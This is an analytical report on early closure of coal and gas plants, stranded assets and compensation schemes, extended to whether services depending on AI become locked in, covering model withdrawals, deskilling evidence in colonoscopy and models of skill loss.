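This sum treats wages and local taxes as savings because the owner stops paying them, but the workers and the town lose that income. Srivastav and Zaehringer add severance pay, the clean-up of polluted soil and water, and fees for breaking contracts early to the costs. Germany set aside up to €40 billion for its coal regions, about nine times the €4.35 billion it agreed to pay the owners of its lignite (brown coal) plants. Some of the regional money pays for roads and research institutes that might have been worth building anyway, so not all of it is a cost of closure.

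### How early plants close in climate scenarios

Scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C usually come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. In most of them, power plants close when a rising carbon price makes them more expensive to run than to replace. The published results often omit the plants' ages at closure. *Early retirement of power plants in climate mitigation scenarios* (Fofrich 2020) inferred these ages for 171 scenarios from six models.

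The method starts from a list of the world's existing coal and gas plants and their ages. Each scenario gives the amount of coal and gas power each region uses each year. Fofrich assumed that every plant runs for its usual hours up to a fixed age, and added new plants where the existing ones couldn't supply that amount. When the plants could generate more power than the scenario included, Fofrich counted the emissions from the surplus as excess. For example, if a region's coal plants could supply 90 terawatt-hours in 2040 but the scenario includes only 40, generating the other 50 would emit about 45 Mt that year.

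If plants ran for 37 years, the historical average, they would emit more over the century than the scenarios allow. The median excess was 188 Gt in scenarios likely to avoid 2 °C, 220 Gt in 1.5 °C scenarios, and 112 Gt even in scenarios that allow 3 °C. Plants in the 1.5 °C scenarios emit only about 183 Gt in total, so running them for 37 years would more than double their emissions. To stay within the two stricter limits, coal plants have to close one to three decades earlier than they have in the past, and many Chinese plants have to close before they are 20 years old.

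Most of the excess comes from plants that already exist. Fofrich notes that the figures may be too high, because owners can run ageing plants less or mothball them. But the models' projections typically begin in 2005 and do not use the real ages of today's plants, so they may understate how many young plants would have to close.

At $10 a tonne, an excess of 188 Gt would mean writing off about $1.9 trillion. *Concentration of Asset Owners Exposed to Power Sector Stranded Assets* (von Dulong, 2023) also studied a 2 °C limit. Its estimate was much lower, at $500 billion for power plants in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Global Trade Review's *Pursuing warming target could strand US$500bn in power sector assets*. The estimates use different scenarios and ways of valuing a plant, so the total is uncertain by a factor of several.

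*Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* turns the same problem into a rule that a government could apply, an age limit for coal plants. Cui and her co-authors put a list of individual plants into one of the models and looked for the highest limit that would keep coal capacity in line with each temperature goal.

| Coal plants that open after 2018 | Maximum age for 2 °C | Maximum age for 1.5 °C |
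|---|---|---|
| None | 35 years | 20 years |
| Those then under construction (223 GW) | 30 years | 15 years |
| All those then proposed (about 600 GW) | 25 years | 10 years |

Each new plant shortens the permitted life of all the others, which imposes a cost on their owners. The first row of the table is out of date because the world opened 97 GW of coal capacity in 2025 alone. The limits also depend on removing a great deal of CO2 later in the century by burning biomass and capturing the emissions. If biomass supplied a quarter less energy, coal plants would have to close another five years earlier.

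How early a 35-year limit closes coal plants depends on what counts as a normal life. Cui and her colleagues assumed 50 years, which makes the limit 15 years early. But in Tong and colleagues' data, coal units that had closed by 2018 had lasted 36 years on average, and by that standard the limit is only one year early.

The burden also differs between countries. By 2030, the 35-year limit would close 89% of the coal capacity that the United States had in 2017 and 79% of the European Union's, but only 12% of China's and 20% of India's. Most of the American and European plants have little value left to write off. The 20-year limit would also close younger plants in Asia, whose owners would lose about half the construction cost. Even that would be too slow for the 1.5 °C scenario, which leaves about 120 GW of coal capacity worldwide by 2030, because China alone would still have more than twice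 that much in plants under 20 years old.

### How delay raises the bill

Two studies from the same project examined what happens if governments do little until 2030 and then try to limit warming to 2 °C. Delay uses up the carbon budget and gives developers time to build more plants that will have to close early.

Bertram, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Carbon lock-in through capital stock inertia associated with weak near-term climate policies*, compared nine models, set up so that investors before 2030 did not foresee the stricter policy to come. In eight of them, weak policy left CO2 emissions in 2030 between 8 and 24 Gt higher than on the cheapest path, mostly because of coal power. Owners then had to close large numbers of coal plants between 2030 and 2050, which avoided up to 200 Gt of CO2.

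Two models produced no scenario that met the target after the delay. One of them had no option to close plants early, which explains its failure. In the models that did meet the target, further cuts or removing CO2 from the air had to make up for the delay after 2050. Bertram and colleagues warn that most of the models leave out political obstacles to closing so many plants, so the real transition may be slower.

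So far, the world has done better than the weak-policy case. In models that cover only energy and industry, 2030 emissions were 44.2 Gt in that case and 37.3 Gt in a case with stronger pledges. Fossil emissions in 2026 are about 38 Gt. But in most of the models, even the stronger pledges left emissions higher than the cheapest path.

Johnson, Krey and colleagues (2015), in *Stranded on a low-carbon planet*, looked more closely at coal, using one model and seven emission targets for 2030. Under every target, the world's coal plants had to close at an average rate of about 60 GW a year between 2011 and 2050. The decline began around 2020 under the strictest target, but under the weakest, coal power kept growing until 2030 and then almost disappeared within about ten years, so many of the plants that closed were nearly new. Gas plants lost less because their decline came later and more gradually.

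They also found that keeping old coal plants open longer can reduce the write-offs if it replaces new construction. Running the example plant for ten more years would emit 42 Mt, whereas a new coal plant would commit 167 Mt and leave its owner with a large unpaid investment if policy tightened. Exempting existing plants from climate policy would avoid the write-offs altogether but reduce the chance of staying below 2 °C.

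### When would owners close on their own?

The scenarios above mostly describe what would be cheapest for the whole economy. Rhoden (2026), in *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, instead used data on 850 plants in 32 countries to calculate the carbon price at which closing a plant is the owner's best choice. In the model, an owner decides every five years whether to keep a plant running or close it for good and pay to dismantle it. Electricity sells for €80 per MWh, and the carbon price moves at random between a central value and levels 50% above and below it.

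| Fuel | Closing price if the carbon price is certain | If it is uncertain | Uncertain, electricity at €50 | Uncertain, electricity at €110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | €41 | €45 | €0 | €138 |
| Hard coal | €42 | €47 | €8 | €86 |
| Lignite | €62 | €68 | €36 | €100 |

Uncertainty about the future carbon price raises the carbon price at which owners close their plants by about 11%, because an owner who waits may see the price fall. A government could therefore close as many plants with a steady carbon price as with a volatile one about a tenth higher. Gas plants close before lignite plants, even though lignite plants emit nearly three times as much CO2 per MWh, because lignite is so cheap that the plants burning it can afford a much higher carbon price.

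The European carbon price averaged about €80 in 2025, so by this calculation every plant should already have closed. They have not, most likely because the model leaves out much of their income. It omits payments for keeping capacity available, and it assumes every plant earns the average electricity price, although a gas plant that runs for a quarter of the year can choose the hours when power is expensive. It also omits the rise in electricity prices if many plants closed at once. Rhoden cites an earlier study of a single coal plant, in which the carbon price at which the plant would close was €46 if the owner could only run or close it, but €162 if the owner could also shut it temporarily.

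The "cost of delay" in the paper's title is an amount of CO2, not money. If all 850 plants stayed open until the model's period ends in 2049, they would emit 5.7 Gt more than if their owners followed the rule. At an €80 carbon price, every plant would close immediately under the rule, so the 5.7 Gt is the total that the plants would emit if they stayed open. Rhoden treats it as an upper bound because it ignores closures that owners and governments have already announced. Lignite plants make up 15% of the capacity but account for 41% of these emissions.

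### What governments have paid

A government that wants to compensate owners must find out how much they would lose, and the owners have an incentive to exaggerate. Starting in 2020, Germany tried to solve this problem with auctions for its hard-coal plants. Owners submitted sealed bids for the payment they wanted per megawatt to close, and the government accepted the best offers. To discourage owners from holding out, it lowered the maximum payment over time and said that from 2027 it could order closures without compensation. If a round attracted too few bids, the oldest plant had to close without payment.

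The first auction paid €317 million for 4.8 GW, an average of about €66,000 per megawatt. The cost per tonne of emissions avoided depends on how long the plants would otherwise have run. Rhoden's figures for European hard coal imply that a 1-gigawatt plant emits about 1.4 Mt a year. At that rate, the average payment comes to €8 per tonne if the plant would have run for six more years, and €46 if its owner would have closed it in a year anyway.

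Srivastav and Zaehringer suspect that some payments were of the second kind, because winners of the first round had to stop operating within a month, which suited owners who already planned to close. Two-thirds of the capacity in that round belonged to modern plants, including the Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which opened in 2015. The ranking favoured plants with high total emissions. Modern plants emit less per unit of electricity but more in total, because they run more.

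Closing a plant also frees emission permits that other European companies can use, so the German government announced that it would cancel a matching number. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies. By January 2023, operators had announced that 12 plants, with 40% of the capacity that Germany had paid to close, would temporarily return to the market.

Lignite plants had too few owners for an auction, so the government negotiated. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. In 2022, RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years before the legal deadline, without asking for more money. This suggests that RWE expected little profit from the plants' last years, and that the original payment may have been generous.

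The Canadian province of Alberta negotiated with three companies and paid them a little over C$1 billion. In Ontario, a public company owned the remaining coal plants and wrote off their value, and coal fell from a quarter of the province's electricity supply to nothing by 2014. Chile offered loans to build renewable plants to owners who scrapped coal ones.

The Asian Development Bank has tried to arrange cheaper finance for owners who agree to close coal plants early. Its first Indonesian project was Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt plant on Java, which was to close in 2035, nearly seven years before its contract ended. At the example plant's rates, this would have avoided about 18 Mt of CO2. The Indonesian government dropped the plan in late 2025, even though richer countries had promised in 2022 to mobilise $20 billion for the country's move away from coal. It argued that the plant was too new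 and efficient to be a good choice for early closure. In the Philippines, the energy company ACEN sold a 246-megawatt coal plant in 2022 under an agreement to retire it by 2040, at about age 25.

Long-term power contracts can make a buy-out expensive, but a buy-out can also save the electricity buyer money. Suppose a utility owes the owner of a mostly idle coal plant $100 million a year for ten more years, and the owner spends $30 million of that each year on wages and maintenance. Ignoring interest, the owner would be no worse off closing the plant for $700 million now, and the utility would save $300 million. The utility would also have little electricity to replace. Agreeing on a price is difficult because the owner knows the true cost of upkeep and the utility does not.

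Owners who get no compensation may sue. After the Netherlands banned coal power from 2030, RWE and Uniper, another German energy company, brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement that protects foreign investors in energy. RWE asked for €1.4 billion. In 2022 a Dutch court rejected the companies' parallel claims, and both later withdrew from the treaty cases. The German government, by contrast, agreed in 2021 to pay the owners of the country's nuclear plants about €2.4 billion in compensation. Srivastav and Zaehringer give the risk of such lawsuits as one reason Alberta chose to pay.

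### Who bears the loss

The amounts per tonne are small compared with most estimates of the damage from CO2, so the world would gain overall from many early closures. But the losses fall on particular people. Von Dulong found that in some countries a few owners hold most of the power plants that would become stranded assets, which lose their value earlier than their owners expected. Tocco's *A $770 Billion Climate Cost Lands on just 25 Power Companies* (2026) summarises a later study that estimated the exposure of the 25 largest owners at over $770 billion under a 1.5 °C limit. Companies with tens of billions at stake have good reason to pay for lobbyists and lawyers.

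The loss is less concentrated for oil and gas. Stranded oil and gas assets belong largely to private investors in rich countries, many of whom hold them through pension funds, according to *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022). Few people will campaign to keep an oil field open if they don't know their pension fund has a stake in it, but a government may hesitate to close the field if that would reduce their pensions.

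Some evidence suggests that the prospect of losses affects how plants run. Grant, Hansen and colleagues (2024) found in *A worldwide analysis of stranded fossil fuel assets' impact* that between 2009 and 2018 power plants emitted more CO2 in countries where a 1.5 °C limit would devalue more fossil-fuel assets. Owners may be using their fuel while they can. But countries with large reserves also tend to have cheap fuel and governments that favour it, so the correlation alone does not establish this motive.

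Compensation can weaken resistance to closures by moving the loss from owners to taxpayers. It may also reward the companies that resisted longest, and some economists worry that developers will build plants in the hope of being paid to close them. Srivastav and Zaehringer think auctions limit this danger, since the owner of a new plant would need a high payment and would probably be outbid by owners of older ones. Another proposal would make the owners of coal plants that stay open pay for those that close, in proportion to their plants' emissions. This would spare taxpayers and make staying open less attractive, but it gives the remaining owners a reason to sue.

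### Capturing the CO2 or running less

Owners could keep their plants, and much of their value, by fitting equipment to capture the CO2. Johnson and colleagues found that this could substantially reduce stranded coal capacity only if the technology spread quickly. In a statement from IIASA (2014), the Austrian institute where most of them worked, Krey called relying on carbon capture "a risky strategy". If owners build coal plants expecting to add capture equipment and it proves too expensive, more plants will have to close in less time. Cui and colleagues add that in many places renewable power may cost less than power from a coal plant with capture equipment.

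Operators are already running plants less, which can avoid nearly as much CO2 as closing them. If the example plant went into reserve at age 12 and ran for 5% of the year until it was 40, it would emit 11 Mt instead of 117 Mt. Somebody would have to pay its fixed costs of $46.4 million a year, or about $12 per tonne of CO2 avoided. That is a reasonable price if the grid needs the plant on windless winter evenings, but the money would be wasted if other plants could supply that power.

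A reserve plant also remains available in an emergency, as the German plants were in 2022. But the emission cuts are less secure because the plant can be run more again, as with China's underused plants. A government can limit this risk by capping the plant's yearly hours or the coal it may burn, though a later government could lift the cap far more easily than rebuild a dismantled plant.

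## Dependence on AI systems: what has been observed

Databases of power plants record the opening date, size and fuel of most units, so researchers can estimate what closing one would cost. No such record appears to exist for services that depend on AI. The evidence about these services comes from company notices, a government order that removed two AI models for nearly three weeks, a few studies of professional skill, and several papers that apply the idea of lock-in to AI.

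### Lock-in as a claim about AI

In *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022) applied the idea of carbon lock-in to AI. They argue that AI is changing from a tool that improves existing infrastructure into infrastructure that schools, hospitals, banks and governments will rely on. A society that could not do without AI would also be stuck with its environmental costs, such as electricity and cooling water use, mining for chip materials and discarded hardware.

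Their support is mostly conceptual. They take four properties of infrastructure from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and show that AI has each of them. AI sits inside other technologies, people use it without noticing, they notice it when it breaks, and engineers build it on existing systems. Search advertising and film recommendations fit this description well, but so do many things that people could easily give up.

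During the Facebook outage of 2021, many businesses in Ghana could not function, which shows that they depended on Facebook but not that they depended on its AI. Facebook uses AI to sort posts and target advertising, but a faulty change to the company's network caused the outage, and the businesses lost their way of reaching customers.

Later work has repeated the argument more than tested it. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) list path dependence among the ways AI could harm the environment, citing Robbins and van Wynsberghe. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six experts, but they describe the interviews as illustrations rather than evidence.

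Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, use "lock-in" differently, to mean that people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills and the ability to function independently, which leaves society vulnerable when AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They think this is already happening to individuals, societies and nations, and that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They support this with detailed scenarios, which can illustrate how a failure might unfold but can't establish how likely it is.

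The two claims need different evidence because the environmental harm that worries Robbins and van Wynsberghe would arise even if AI never failed, while the harm that Kim and colleagues describe occurs only when it fails. How much harm a failure does depends on the fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that could run a service without its AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and physical access needed to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. Retained expertise and rehearsed procedures would make the interruption less harmful. This is also an argument, without data on how many organisations have a fallback.

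### Chips, buildings and contracts

Technology companies publish how long they expect their servers to last, because this determines how much of the cost they deduct from each year's profit. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have used six years. In 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years, and Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Some investors think two or three years would be more realistic for AI chips.

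These are accounting estimates, and an owner may run a chip for longer or scrap it sooner. Most AI chips are also too new for anyone to know how long they will last. If chips last about six years and the stock stays the same size, owners replace roughly 17% of it each year.

Data centre buildings last much longer than the servers inside them. Amazon spreads the cost of its buildings over as much as 40 years, long enough for six or seven generations of servers. Contracts vary in length. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported at the end of 2024 that its customer contracts ran for about four years on average, while Microsoft agreed that year to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island. Gas plants built for data centres could also outlast several generations of chips.

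Robbins and van Wynsberghe warn of an environmental cost that society will be "locked into for decades", which fits the buildings and the power supply better than the chips. But how long any of these last does not indicate how hard it would be for a hospital or a bank to stop using AI. A service can depend on AI for 30 years while its supplier replaces every chip five times, and a new data centre can lose its customers within a year.

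### How easily users change models

Software companies retire AI models far faster than anyone replaces hardware. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, offers models from several developers. On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six of them on 1 September, and suggested a replacement for each. On 3 September it announced that it would retire four more on 2 October, including two of the replacements it had suggested in July, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer who switched to Gemini 3.6 Flash on the last possible day therefore had to switch again a month later.

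Choosing another model from a menu takes seconds, but a careful user also has to check that the new one does the work equally well. Suppose a company runs 200 automated tasks on one model, and testing each task on a replacement takes two hours. Each change then takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. When providers retire models often, users have to repeat this work regularly, but they also stay in practice at switching, which should make them less likely to become locked into any single model.

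No supplier can retire a copy of a model with downloadable weights that a company runs on its own computers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing such Chinese models from American companies would take years. This is a forecast, and the time would depend on how a company uses the model. GitHub gave users 29 days' notice before it retired Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but it suggested a newer Kimi model as the replacement. A company that has retrained a model on its own data and built products around it would have far more to redo than those users.

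Work that AI has already done may also create dependence, because it remains when the model changes. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) argues that as AI agents take over writing, testing and revising software, new path dependencies arise and control over the means of producing software becomes strategically important. She observes that the agents' plans, working notes and discarded versions are often temporary, whereas human engineers traditionally kept approved documents. If so, a human team that had to take over might find little explanation of why the software works as it does. Her analysis concerns where software engineering is heading and does not measure how long such a takeover would take.

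Older software can be very slow to replace. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, identified the ten critical government computer systems most in need of modernisation. They were between about 8 and 51 years old. The oldest had stayed in use through many generations of hardware because the agencies had built their rules and records around the software. It is too early to know whether services built on today's AI models will be as slow to replace.

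### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 a US government order led to an unplanned test of what happens when AI models become unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm to deny its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day, but its other models stayed available.

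The US government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department later lifted the export controls on Fable 5. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

GitHub suspended Fable 5 in Copilot on 12 June and kept the other Claude models. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) gives the most detailed account from a business. Spiro's company, Cosmic, sells software for managing websites, and its customers use AI agents to write and update content. Cosmic moved every agent that relied on Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper Anthropic model. Spiro says that the agents had no downtime and that customers didn't have to do anything. He was also advertising his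 product, and he gives no figures on whether the agents' work got worse.

There appears to be no public account of a hospital, bank or government service that stopped working because of the withdrawal. But Fable 5 had been on sale in Copilot for only three days, so few organisations had had time to depend on it, and a similar model from the same company was immediately available. The episode shows that some users can replace a new model within hours, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a service that has relied on AI for years, or if every model were lost at the same time.

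Cosmic's arrangement has the same limit. Its software looks for the best remaining model from the same developer, which works when a government bans one model but would fail if the government shut off the whole company. Opus 4.8 was also a substitute rather than a fallback, because people did not have to take over any of the work.

When Fable 5 returned, Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back, so a model chosen in an emergency became the default. The effect is minor because customers could reverse it with one setting, but some will have stayed on Opus 4.8 because nobody changed it.

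Users of Mythos 5 may have had more to lose, because Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations for work such as finding security flaws. Days before the order, the company had been discussing access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web (2026). European organisations that build their defences around such a model depend on US government decisions as well as on Anthropic's computers.

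An unrelated fault during the withdrawal removed more models at once. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) reports that on 17 June a change to GitHub's own settings made most of Copilot's advanced chat models unavailable worldwide for 69 minutes. Users could still choose one of the few that remained, and the fault occurred at a quiet time of day. Anyone planning to switch to another developer's model within Copilot would have found most of the alternatives unavailable too, because GitHub supplied them all through one system.

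A month later, a fault on a developer's side caused requests to its model to fail. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that an average of 1.4% of requests failed over four and a half hours on 16 July, with a peak of about 31%. Users could again avoid the problem by choosing another model. A service would need models from more than one developer, and more than one way to reach them, to withstand both kinds of failure.

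### Colonoscopy after doctors had worked with AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system which marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI after the system arrived with those done in the three months before. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

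The share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% (795 examinations) to 22.4% (648 examinations). Communications of the ACM cites this result as a sign of deskilling. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone but could be small.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never worked with the AI, so another change at these centres could have caused the fall. Critics pointed to workload, since tired or hurried doctors miss more. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three.

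The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the system arrived, although trials usually find that such systems help doctors detect more growths. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the workload or the patients had changed, and the study cannot separate these explanations. It also did not test whether detection recovered after the doctors had worked without AI for a while, so it does not show whether any loss of skill is lasting.

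*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects similar findings from other fields. In one experiment, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students in exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the difference, so how people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. In simulator tests, 38% to 44% of airline pilots who had mostly relied on autopilots failed basic tasks that required keeping track of the flight.

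The evidence on pilots is less consistent than this suggests. Park and colleagues say that pilots keep their manual skills and mainly lose the thinking skills that automation has taken over. But the title of one of the two studies they cite for this says that automation erodes "fine-motor flying skills".

### Arthur's equation applied to delegation

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model, with its bonus for every earlier adopter, to the choice between checking an AI system's work and accepting it as it comes. The value to each person of a way of working is

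value = P(n) ÷ C + r × n

where n is the number of people who work that way, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort it takes, and r is the bonus for working as others do. The change from Arthur is that quality depends on n. When many people accept AI output unchecked, errors spread from one person's work into another's, and fewer people remain able to spot them.

Suppose accepting AI output unchecked takes an effort of 2 and gives results of quality 10 at first, falling by 0.1 for every thousand users. Careful checking takes an effort of 3 and always gives quality 10. The value of each method is its quality divided by its effort, plus a bonus of 0.08 for every thousand people who use it. The first person accepts the output unchecked, because 10 ÷ 2 = 5 is more than 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3. Everyone else does the same, because every thousand new users add 0.08 to the value of accepting unchecked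 output, while the drop in quality takes away only 0.05.

| Users, if all choose the same method | Quality without checking | Value without checking | Value with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

With 50,000 users, everyone would be better off if they all checked. But a single person who started checking would get only 3.3, because nobody else checks. Hila calls this outcome delegation lock-in.

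This does not follow from the equation for all values. An extra user makes unchecked work more attractive only if r is larger than the resulting loss of quality divided by C. With a bonus of 0.03 in the example, the value would fall from 5 to 4 as users reached 50,000, and people would have more and more reason to reconsider. Hila's account of quality is also inconsistent. The equation assumes that quality always falls as use grows, but in the text it can rise at first and falls only past a threshold.

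Hila describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, so the remedy is for somebody to enforce the rules. In the example above, however, a person surrounded by 50,000 careful users would get 7.3 by checking and only 5 by stopping. Once enough people had started checking together, they would have no reason to go back. A profession might then need only to organise the change, for instance through a shared standard for stating which results a person has checked.

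Hila describes two other possible outcomes. Enough people may keep checking to prevent a complete shift, or employers and regulators may require records of where results came from. The paper has no data on which outcome is most likely, and nobody has measured r or the effect of widespread use on quality.

### A model in which unused skill barely recovers

Park and colleagues start from the idea that people learn by practising, forget what they do not practise, and learn faster when they already know something. Their model has two quantities that run from 0 to 1: human skill, H, and the share of the work that people hand to AI, D. They change over time as follows:

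change in H = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

change in D = D × (1 − D) × [γ × (K − H) + δ × D]

The first term in the equation for H is learning, at rate α, which happens only on work that people still do themselves, and the second is forgetting, at rate β. In the equation for D, people hand over more work when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own, and also when others do. γ and δ set the strength of these two effects. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people start learning again even when H is zero.

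As long as the AI is less capable than a fully skilled person, the model has two stable outcomes: people either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything. Early conditions determine which outcome occurs, which is the kind of path dependence Arthur described.

The authors conclude that the second outcome is almost impossible to leave. They put the time needed to recover at about 1 ÷ (α × ε), or 100 ÷ α. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If the AI disappears and people do all the work, solving it for a start from zero skill gives

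time to regain half the skill = ln(102) ÷ (1.01 × α) ≈ 4.6 ÷ α

and about 6.7 ÷ α for nine-tenths. Recovery is slow only at first, because each gain in skill speeds up further learning. The simulations in the paper agree with this. When the authors cut ε from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery took 78 units of time instead of 28, less than three times as long. By their rule it should have taken 25 times as long.

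They also write that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. The learning rate they fitted to school results is 0.013, and the forgetting rate is 0.004. If these are yearly rates, regaining half of a completely lost skill would take about 350 years, but ten years of total delegation would remove only 4% of the skill. A learning rate taken from national exam averages is also a poor guide to how fast a profession can retrain, since new doctors learn colonoscopy in a few years.

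The forgetting rates have some basis in data, but each one rests on a single observation.

| Field | Observation | Fitted β | Time to lose half the skill at full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 17% lower scores after four sessions with GPT-4 | 0.047 a session | 15 sessions |
| Colonoscopy | detection down by 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | 35 weeks |
| Navigation | satellite navigation went with weaker spatial memory over three years, read as a 30% loss | 0.01 a month | 6 years |
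| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a task, read as a 38% loss over 20 years | 0.002 a month | 29 years |

A formula with one adjustable number will fit any single observation exactly, so these fits do not test the model. Some of the observations may not show forgetting. The students who scored lower than those who had practised without AI may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. Whether a pilot passes a test does not show how much skill the pilot has lost, because a pilot can fail with some skill left or pass after losing some.

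The colonoscopy figure assumes full delegation, although the doctors used AI in only about half of the examinations and still watched the screen. At a decay rate of 0.02 a week, a year of full delegation would cut a detection rate of 28.4% to about 10%. A hospital that has used such a system for years could test the figure by checking whether its doctors' detection rate falls that low when they work without it.

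Park and colleagues also fitted the learning and forgetting equation to mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The equation closely matched 102 results with only three adjustable numbers. But nearly all of these results predate the wide use of chatbots, so they provide little evidence about AI. Scores also depend on teaching, migration and the pandemic, and the researchers accept that the fit does not establish a cause.

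Their most striking result comes from simulations of 100 imaginary people, in which human skill suddenly collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. Average skill settles at 0.59 when K, the AI's ability as a fraction of an expert's, is 0.85, at 0.16 when K is 0.90, and at 0.05 when K is 0.95. Their comparison of exam scores puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. They say the evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

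Another model with a tipping point implies better prospects for recovery. MIT's summary of *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, describes a temporary ban on AI agents to let people rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. That policy makes sense only if lost knowledge can return within a reasonable time. The two models therefore differ on recovery, the point that matters most for irreversibility. A study that followed professionals for a year or two after they stopped using AI would help settle the question.

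Park and colleagues also simulated regular practice without AI. With K at 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks unaided raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but 0.31 is still well below the 0.5 they treat as the minimum for resilience. Reaching 0.5 took two days of practice in every five. American aviation regulators already recommend that airline pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low.

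Breakdowns also improve skill in the model, because people have to do the work themselves. With K at 0.90, skill nearly tripled when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. The June withdrawal lasted about 5% of a year, but users who switched to another AI model did not get this practice.

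## Does the carbon case carry over to AI? The argument premise by premise

None of this evidence shows that a service which depends on AI is as hard to give up as a coal plant. The claim that it will be rests largely on analogy. Robbins and van Wynsberghe observe that coal plants are expensive to build but cheap to operate, which makes them hard to replace, and they fear a similar outcome for AI. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

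1. AI-dependent services contain assets that are costly to install and cheap to keep.
2. Firms, skills, contracts and rules adapt to these services.
3. The stock of services grows before their harms are clear.
4. Each addition lasts long enough to matter.
5. Whoever would order an exit remains able to do so.

If these premises hold, early decisions about where to use AI fix much of what follows. The fifth premise, unlike the others, limits the conclusion. Parliaments and regulators can still order coal plants to close if they accept the cost. If dependence on AI weakened that ability, AI could be harder to give up than coal, and the danger would be greater than the carbon record suggests.

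### Costly to install, cheap to keep

The example coal plant stays open at prices too low to justify building a new one, because its owner has already paid for construction. Most AI users pay for what they use, while the supplier pays for chips and training. The supplier therefore has the same reason as the plant's owner to keep operating, but its customers have much less money tied up.

Customers do have some costs of their own. They connect the AI system to their records, rewrite procedures and retrain staff, and they may dismiss the people who used to do the work. Suppose an insurer pays human assessors $5 million a year. It spends $2 million installing an AI system that does the job equally well for $1 million a year, and lets the assessors go. Returning to human assessors would cost $3 million for recruitment and training, plus an extra $4 million a year in running costs. The $2 million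 is already spent, so it no longer affects the choice. Over ten years, returning would cost $43 million. More than nine-tenths of that is the $40 million in higher running costs, which reflects AI being cheaper, and only the $3 million for recruitment and training results from the switch itself.

That obstacle can grow. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) treats lost skill as a switching cost of leaving AI, one that rises the longer people have relied on it. This cost may keep rising until the last person who remembers the work has retired, whereas the value left to write off on a coal plant falls every year.

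Dependence is not a fault when it serves people well, as almost everybody's dependence on electricity does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly argues that a person's deference to AI is not a problem in itself, but becomes one if, for example, it distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own.

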